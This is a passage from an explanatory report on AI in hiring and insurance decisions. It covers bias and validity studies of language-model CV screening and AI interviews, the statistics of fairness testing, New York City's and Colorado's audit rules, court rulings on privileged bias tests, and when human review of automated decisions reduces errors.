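An applicant's rank can also depend on the order in which a model sees the CVs. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two CVs at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time if it came first. In lists of four, the strongest CV did best when it was listed last. An employer can reduce this problem by running each comparison in every order, but that takes 24 runs for a list of four and more than 3.6 million for a list of ten.

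### Does the score predict good work?

A hiring score is valid if it predicts how well people would do the job. Employers struggle to measure this because they see job performance only for the people they hire (the selective labels problem), and those people tend to have similar scores.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The employer hires the 200 with the highest scores. Their scores are bunched together, so differences in performance depend more on other things. The correlation among the people hired is

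*r*(hired) = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores (the standard deviation) among those hired, divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, hiring the top fifth makes *u* about 0.47, and the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.26. An employer that looked only at its staff would think the test much weaker than it is.

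Statisticians call this range restriction, and they can use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation among all applicants. But the calculation assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants. The employer can't check this without hiring some of them. Recruiters' good judgement can make the distortion worse. If they hire low scorers only when something else about them is impressive, the low scorers on the staff will be unusually good, and the test may appear useless.

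Researchers can avoid the missing data by testing an easier task, in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used 186 real job descriptions to build pairs of CVs in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one to three further qualifications. They asked nine language models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. When the better candidate had three extra qualifications, most models were right at least 95% of the time. With one extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only about 55%. Most errors were cases where the model declined to choose, which takes up some of a recruiter's time but is less harmful than rejecting the better candidate.

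Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average when the researchers used real CVs. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so today's best models may do this task easily. But predicting who will be good at the job is much harder than recognising that one CV lists more qualifications.

### Race, sex, age and disability

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. The largest recent American experiment of this kind involved about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often, or 1.6 points less often after adjusting for differences between employers and occupations.

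Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of applications for real American vacancies. They asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended inviting candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, close to the human gap. The 13 later models either showed no significant difference or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

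In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked a different question and got a different result. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, these explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. A parser that hides names would therefore leave much of the gap.

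| Study | What the models had to do | Race or ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invite the candidate or not | Oldest model favoured white names; later ones were neutral or favoured Black names | Oldest model favoured men; most later ones favoured women |
| Castleman and colleagues | Choose between equally qualified candidates | Some models favoured Black candidates | Some models favoured women |
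| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Differences varied between models | All models gave men higher figures |

These results may be compatible. A model may have learned both that employers should invite women and that women earn less, so it could favour a woman for an interview and then suggest a lower salary for her. An employer that used one model for both tasks would need to check it on each.

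A model's bias also depends on the job and the prompt. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black and female candidates for a software engineering job, but the differences shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

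A model can also treat individuals arbitrarily without disadvantaging a group on average. Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with protected castes had no significant overall effect. Yet one model scored two versions of a CV 55 and 78 when only the surname differed. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and in some of them the other group's surname scored higher. Still, a 23-point difference could easily decide whether a recruiter opens the application.

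The best evidence about real applicants comes from a pymetrics tool that doesn't read CVs. Selection rates looked similar across racial groups when Bommasani and colleagues combined all positions. But when they examined each position separately, about 11% of those they could test had a gap large enough to count as adverse impact on Black applicants under the US impact-ratio test, even though pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model.

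There is less evidence on disability. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that language models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability over otherwise identical candidates who disclosed one. Candidates who declined to answer also did worse than those who said they had none. Employers often ask this question for diversity monitoring, so they can avoid the problem by withholding the answers from the model.

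None of these experiments on language models varied the applicant's age, although age is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a large supplier of hiring software. A graduation date reveals age almost as clearly as a date of birth. Human recruiters are a poor standard for comparison. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that employers discriminated against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

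### Interviews with an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI interviews, which involved applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covers 53,660 applications, which the researchers randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. About 13,000 other applicants could choose between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

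Among applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a difference of about ten offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

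Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, possibly because they marked more generously when they hadn't conducted the interview themselves. If they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires would probably have left sooner. But among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. According to the abstract of the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), the productivity of those hired did not decline either. The researchers suggest that the AI helped because it asked its questions more consistently.

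The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that took part. He told Chicago Booth that voice AI is currently best suited to high-volume jobs with structured interviews.

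In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI interview gives recruiters useful information. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Among candidates chosen with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from CVs and a keyword-based score.

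The estimated difference of 17.5 points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. In a second experiment with 34,493 applicants, the difference was 20 points, but the plausible range included zero. Two of the four authors work at micro1, the company that makes the interviewer. Passing another interview also doesn't show that a candidate will do the job well.

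AI interviews cost employers little, partly because applicants put in the time. The 1,108 interviews took applicants about 650 hours, at 35 minutes each. Roughly three-quarters of the people invited did not complete an interview.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared AI and human scores for the same interviews. More than 3,000 Americans applied for technology jobs, and the researchers asked most of them to record answers to questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the recordings. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a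 year later. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended too much on the first answer.

This evidence is unusually good because it includes people the employer didn't hire. But it measures success anywhere in the labour market, as shown on LinkedIn. Most of the largest American companies use the same AI tool, so its scores may predict who gets a job partly because other employers rely on them.

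The recorded interviews also reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete one. An employer that gains women through the scoring could therefore lose some because of the recorded format. In the Philippines, by contrast, 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI, but they were choosing between two live conversations and had already passed an initial screening.

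### When applicants use AI too

Applicants now use language models to write application documents that employers also assess with language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 human-written CVs. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one. The major models' bias towards their own summaries, measured as the difference between the rates at which they picked each version, ranged from 67% to 82%. At 82%, a model picked its own version about 91% of the time and the human version about 9%. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

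The effect looks much smaller when the scoring model also sees the rest of the application. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine models score the applications out of 10. When the scoring models saw only the letters, those by the most favoured writing model scored 0.45 points above the average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on average.

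Xu and colleagues had each model choose between two descriptions of the same person, so even a slight preference for its own style could decide nearly every case. In a real applicant pool, differences between people usually matter more, but not always. In the worst combination of models that Pagan and colleagues tested, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of who or what wrote the letter. Applicants who used small models that run on their own laptops did worst, which puts people who can't pay for a better model at a disadvantage.

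The larger effect may be on the number of applications. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, cite a report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year. If an employer's applications rise from 400 to 580 and its recruiter still reads 20, she reads 3.4% of them instead of 5%. This gives each applicant a reason to send more applications and the employer a reason to rely more on software.

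A good cover letter also becomes less informative when anyone can produce one. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some of its users a button that writes a letter tailored to the job. Cui and colleagues analysed more than five million letters and found that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores on the site, which presumably made it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

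*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the same website to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers get hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires, but who gets hired may still have changed.

### The same rejection ten times

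If one employer wrongly rejects a candidate, she can usually try another. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, each with a 0.5 probability of wrongly rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same decision from a shared tool, the chance is one in two. The average is five wrongful rejections either way, but with the shared tool she gets either none or ten.

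*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed repeatedly. He eventually learned that the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently given him a lower score because of a mental health condition.

Bommasani and colleagues measured how often people are rejected for every job they apply to, using data on 3.4 million people who applied through pymetrics to 156 employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The average rejection rate for a position was 41.8%, so if these rejections were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. That comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce after allowing for these differences.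 They found no such excess in the experiment with 83,000 applications to large companies, which presumably didn't all use one supplier.

Very few people applied to different employers that used exactly the same model. But pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period. In a simulation where people applied to more jobs like those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Each of the 939 people in the simulation passed at least one of the 495 models, so applying for different kinds of jobs would have helped.

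Repeated rejection isn't always a mistake, since ten employers using a valid test should all turn down someone who can't do the job. Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure whether the games predict job performance. Sharing a tool also doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If ten firms with one vacancy each use the same ranking, the top candidate can accept only one offer and the other nine firms move down the list, so ten people still get hired. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore focuses on who gets hired. A shared ranking disadvantages people the tool underrates, because they have fewer chances to find an employer that makes different mistakes.

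Buying from different suppliers may not restore those chances. The nine language models that Pagan and colleagues tested came from several companies, yet their rankings of candidates had an average correlation of about 0.91. The researchers deliberately mixed strong and moderate candidates, which makes agreement easier, so the figure would probably be lower among candidates with similar CVs. Even so, the decisions of ten employers using ten different models could be much closer to one shared decision than to ten independent ones.

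## Testing for accuracy and discrimination

If dozens of employers use the same hiring model, one flaw in it can lead dozens of them to reject the same candidate. She is unlikely to find out why, so someone has to look for the flaw deliberately. Companies can test a model on past cases before they release it, and against real outcomes once it is in use. They need to check how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes and refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

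### Accuracy on later cases

A developer who tests a model on the cases it learned from will overestimate its accuracy, so developers usually hold some cases back for testing. Holding back the most recent cases is safer than holding back a random selection. Suppose one garage submitted 40 fraudulent repair bills to an insurer in 2024. A random split puts some of the 40 in the training data and the rest in the test, so the model can score well by recognising the garage. If the developer trains the model on claims up to 2024 and tests it on claims from 2025, the test measures how well it detects fraud committed after the training period, which it will have to do in use.

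The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well a model works. When 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Testers therefore count false positives and false negatives separately, for each group of customers, at the threshold the company will use.

Companies also check calibration, meaning whether a model's scores are accurate as probabilities. If 1,000 claims each score about 0.10 for fraud, about 100 should turn out to be fraudulent. If only 60 do, the shortfall is about four standard errors, too large to put down to chance, and an insurer that sets its threshold from costs will investigate too many people. A model can rank claims correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if every score is twice the true probability. This hardly matters to a recruiter who reads the top 20 CVs, because only the ranking determines which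 CVs those are.

All of these checks require true outcomes, so the random sample of low-scoring claims that helps train a fraud model is just as useful for testing one.

### Taking race out of the data

A model that isn't given customers' race can still produce racially unequal results, though a common defence of such models is that they can't discriminate by race. Suppose half of an insurer's claims come from an eastern district, where 80% of customers are Black and 20% white, and half from a western district where the proportions are reversed. If the model uses only the postcode and flags 10% of eastern claims and 4% of western ones, it flags 8.8% of Black customers' claims (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4%) and 5.2% of white customers'.

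Deleting the postcode may do little to prevent discrimination, because the make of car and the choice of garage can together act as a proxy for it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group since January 2026. However, no law can list every combination of data that might serve as such a proxy. A company that deletes race from all its records also can no longer measure differences in outcomes between racial groups.

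*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes using protected traits to audit hiring decisions but never to score applicants. The audit uses pairs of cases that differ in one trait and should get the same result. The paper recommends that a person review any decision that fails the audit, since a faulty bias detector could otherwise harm the applicants it is meant to protect.

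Paired cases would not have exposed the insurer above, because changing the race on an eastern claim without changing the postcode leaves the score the same. To find the effect of a proxy, the tester has to compare whole groups. But group averages can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. For example, one language model scored the same CV 55 under one surname and 78 under another. It therefore makes sense to run both tests.

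When a company never recorded race, testers can estimate it. In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance, the state's insurance regulator, drafted a rule for life insurers based on a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. The method combines a person's names with where they live. For each race, it multiplies three numbers:

P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

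It then scales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, in a simplified population with only two groups, 40% of people with a customer's surname might be Black and 60% white. If her first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her area, the products are in the ratio 0.4 × 2 × 3 to 0.6 × 1 × 1, or 2.4 to 0.6. The estimated probability that she is Black is 2.4 ÷ 3.0, or 0.80. A tester can count her as 0.8 of a Black customer and 0.2 of a white one.

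These estimates can understate the gap. Suppose that adjusters in both districts flag 10% of Black customers' claims and 5% of white customers'. A tester who estimated race from the district alone would get 8.4% and 6.6%, a gap of 1.8 points instead of 5. Adding names makes the estimate more accurate, but people whose name and address are more typical of another group still distort it. Names and addresses are almost no use for estimating who has a disability.

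### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for hiring comes from US federal guidelines. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). This rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

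If 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.30, or 0.73, which fails. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a tester divides the difference of 0.08 by its standard error:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is the share of all applicants who advance, 0.26, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The standard error is about 0.020, so the difference is about four standard errors. Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two.

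| Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 220 of 1,000 | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 30,000 of 100,000 | 28,500 of 100,000 | 0.95 | 7.4 |

The employer in the second row fails the rule by as much as the first, but a handful of decisions could account for that. The third passes comfortably, although its gap is almost certainly real and 1,500 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's. A test needs both the ratio, which measures how large a gap is, and the standard error, which helps to show whether the gap is real.

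The result also depends on what the employer tests. Suppose it uses a CV screen, an online test and an interview, each with an impact ratio of 0.9. Every stage passes, but the whole process fails, with a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Combining data from different jobs can also hide a problem, as it did in the pymetrics data.

### When two fairness tests conflict

If groups have different rates of fraud, a model generally can't make a score of 0.60 mean the same thing for everyone and also give honest people the same risk of a false flag whatever their group, though both seem reasonable to ask for. In the table below, a model gives every claim a score of either 0.60 or 0.10, and the insurer investigates those that score 0.60. Fraud is much more common in this example than in real claims, to keep the numbers round.

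| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 150 | 250 |
| Scored 0.60 and flagged | 100, of which 60 fraudulent | 300, of which 180 fraudulent |
| Scored 0.10 and paid | 900, of which 90 fraudulent | 700, of which 70 fraudulent |
| Honest claims flagged | 40 of 850 (5%) | 120 of 750 (16%) |
| Frauds missed | 90 of 150 (60%) | 70 of 250 (28%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet an honest person in group B is more than three times as likely to face an investigation. The reason is arithmetic. If *b* is a group's base rate, *v* the share of its flags that are right, and *c* the share of its frauds that the model catches, then

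false positive rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *c*

If two groups have the same *v* and the same *c* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model makes no mistakes.

The insurer could equalise the false positive rates by paying about 212 of group B's 300 high-scoring claims without investigating them. It would then miss more fraud and treat customers with identical scores differently because of their group, which may be unlawful. The base rates may also be unreliable, because some of group B's extra 100 frauds may only reflect closer investigation in the past.

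The measure to prioritize depends on the decision. A customer offer has no correct answer to compare it with, so error rates mean little. Companies can learn more by comparing what each group pays for the same product and how many people in each group get the discount, and by testing pairs of accounts that differ in one trait.

The main concern with a claim flag is its effect on honest claimants, so testing should start with each group's false positive rate and how long honest claimants waited. Calibration also matters because the insurer acts at a fixed threshold. The impact ratio can be badly misleading. If an insurer flags 4% of Black customers' honest claims and 2% of white customers', it leaves 96% and 98% unflagged. The ratio of those shares is 0.98, far above four-fifths, even though Black customers with honest claims are twice as likely to be investigated.

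When software ranks job applicants, a discrimination test should measure who appears in the part of the list that the recruiter reads. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio at the median is 1.00. If the recruiter chooses whom to interview from only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for that group is 0.33. An employer should also check that the score predicts good work, because a random ranking would pass every test of this kind.

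### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. Suppose one model picks 200 applicants, of whom 130 would do the job well, with an impact ratio of 0.72 for women. Another, trained with slightly different settings, also picks 200, of whom 128 would do the job well, with a ratio of 0.88. Most employers would give up two good hires in 200 to close most of the gap between women's and men's selection rates, but they have that choice only if someone trains the second model. Searching for alternatives can also matter in court, because under US employment law even an employer with a valid test can lose a disparate-impact case if it refuses an alternative that would serve it equally well and do less harm.

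A developer who tries 200 models will find some that look fair on the test data by luck, so the chosen model needs another test on fresh cases. Gerchick and colleagues mention the related risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or model that gives the best-looking figures. Even after a second test, a gap between groups may reappear when different people apply, and some pymetrics positions still showed one despite the company's efforts to remove it.

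### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. Employers must post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

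The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the "scoring rate" is the share of a group that scores above the median, so the ranking above would get a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. The law sets no pass mark, and it doesn't require auditors to test for discrimination by age or disability, or to check whether the tool predicts good work.

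When a group is small, a single decision can change its ratio considerably. In the city's own illustration in *The Rules of the City of New York*, an imaginary employer's figures look fine by sex and by race, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless figures, but nobody may notice if a tool treats such a group badly.

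Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These numbers are hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. The paper's title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

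Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The reports in that study had about 30 ratios each, so even if only 4% fall short, a typical report will contain one.

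Missing data is a bigger problem than either figure suggests, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants have no recorded sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 of 150 and the ratio 0.53. If the tool selected those 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.20. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure drops to 28% if the applicants with missing data resemble the others.

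Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The city allows invented "test data" when there isn't enough historical data, and one auditor used scores from a random number generator. Random scores are bound to look fair because they don't depend on the applicant. Employers may also rely on pooled data from other companies that use the tool, so an audit can contain few or none of the employer's own applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing firm, also list data reliability and the choice of groups among the law's problems.

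In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called the city consumer department's enforcement "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

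The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Those refusals matter more than the ten recommendations it accepted, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her and so has nothing to report. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

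The department may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early focus includes algorithmic decision-making. The law firm expects more aggressive investigations.

### Colorado's missing insurance test

Colorado has gone further than most states on insurance, but it hasn't yet settled how insurers should test. A law enacted in June 2021 bars insurers from discriminating unfairly by using outside consumer data, such as purchasing habits, or models that use it. The state insurance division's 2023 draft would have required life insurers to use BIFSG to check underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms (Troutman Pepper, 2023).

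The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have policies and controls designed to find out whether outside data and models lead to racial discrimination. The regulation already applied to life insurers, and it has applied to private car and health insurers since 15 October 2025. Car and health insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request since 1 July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

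The regulation requires insurers to correct any unfair discrimination they detect through the division's testing requirements, but the division hasn't set those requirements yet. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 the division reissued guidance excusing all three kinds of insurer from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts rules. The regulation also doesn't cover home insurance, and it apparently wouldn't cover a fraud model built purely on an insurer's own claims records.

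### Who gets to see the results

On 29 May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could withhold its internal bias tests from the job applicants suing it for discrimination. The tests fell under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, her reasons were that Workday had said its lawyers curated the data, the overall purpose was legal advice and not business use, and it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. The law firm Houston Harbaugh says the privilege covers the data, the code and the results.

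The applicants argued that Workday had given up the privilege by stating in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, because mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give it up. A supplier can therefore tell customers that it tests its software and still withhold the results from a court.

There is a decent argument for keeping test results privileged. If every bad result could become evidence against the company, its lawyers might advise it not to test, and applicants would be worse off than if it had tested privately and fixed the problem. But privilege equally protects a company that finds a gap and leaves it alone. It also makes selective publication easy, because a company could run ten tests under its lawyers' direction, then commission a public audit of whichever version came out best. DLA Piper already suggests that employers consider a privileged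 review of their existing New York audits, to find gaps before a regulator does.

Keeping test results secret can hurt a company in court, because it generally can't rely on the favourable results while withholding the rest. This disadvantage will grow in Connecticut, where Cunningham and Witt report that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases from October 2027. Employers there will then have a reason to run some tests they are willing to disclose.

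Outsiders with the applicants' records could calculate the impact ratios at every stage themselves, without needing the company's own tests. Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to a summary by PYMNTS, as well as its own workforce diversity filings. But Judge Beeler refused to make it hand over its customers' applicant data. Customers own that data under Workday's contract, CDF Labor Law (2026) notes, and the judge found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. The applicants had also subpoenaed third parties for the data, and some told them to ask Workday.

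## When human review corrects a system and when it does not

An insurer can learn from testing that its software gets one claim in ten wrong, but not which claims those are. Companies mostly rely on employees to catch individual mistakes, and several laws treat a person's involvement as the main safeguard. Human review works only some of the time, partly because of how people respond to automated advice and partly because of simple arithmetic.

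### Which cases a person sees

A company can have someone review every case before the decision takes effect. This may not be the safest option, because it leaves the least time for each case, and reviewers who find the software nearly always right get used to agreeing with it.

Reviewers who check only the cases that software marks as doubtful can give each one more attention, but they may never see the mistakes the software makes with the most confidence. A hospital using the pneumonia model described earlier would have had no reason to flag its asthma patients, because the model rated them low risk with high confidence.

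Review on appeal starts with someone who believes the decision is wrong and may have new evidence, but it doesn't help people who never appeal. A manager can also supervise the system by watching for patterns across thousands of decisions and changing the threshold or switching the software off. Monthly figures might quickly show a manager that a hiring tool ranks women too low, which a recruiter reading one CV at a time would probably miss. But the manager couldn't tell from those figures which women deserved an interview.

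Reviewers of individual cases need information that the software lacked or misread. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a property company that won't renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts she won't pay the rent. The company's data include violations of her rental agreement but omit the investigations that cleared her of some of them. Rerunning the software on the same data would produce the same answer, so the reviewer has to look at the evidence she sends.

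The reviewer also needs enough time to read that evidence, the skill to understand it and the authority to change the decision. None of this helps much if disagreeing is risky, as it was for the naviHealth staff who faced discipline when patients' stays differed too much from the prediction. A busy reviewer will also agree more often if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a call to a manager. The Colorado draft would have required a written justification for either choice, so agreeing would have saved less effort.

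### How careful reviewers can add errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers check them all, correct 30% of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct decisions. They fix 300 errors but introduce 450, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 1,000 to 1,150. The reviewers are six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but they still add more errors than they fix because there are nine times as many right decisions.

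Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

which rearranges to

*c* ÷ *o* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

Here the right-hand side is 9, but the reviewers' ratio is 6. To improve on the system, they would have to correct more than 45% of the errors or overturn fewer than 3.3% of the correct decisions. If the system were wrong only 2% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 49. Reviewers who improve a poor system's decisions can therefore make a good system's decisions worse, and a company that upgrades its software without changing its review process may lose part of the gain.

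Choosing the right cases can matter as much as choosing the right reviewers. In the table, the reviewers are equally skilled throughout.

| Cases reviewed | System errors among them | Errors fixed | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left in all 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 1,150 |
| The 2,000 most doubtful | 600 | 180 | 70 | 890 |
| 200 appeals | 100 | 30 | 5 | 975 |

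Reviewing a fifth of the cases turns a loss into a gain because 30% of those cases were decided wrongly. The share is higher among appealed cases, but too few cases are appealed to change the total much, and 900 of the original mistakes never reach a reviewer.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but often they aren't. If all 10,000 decisions were refusals of treatment, and each wrongful refusal did $5,000 of harm to a patient while each wrongful payment cost the insurer $2,000, reviewing every refusal would prevent $1.5 million of harm and lead to $900,000 in mistaken payments. The review would be worth doing even though it increased the number of errors.

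### Following bad advice

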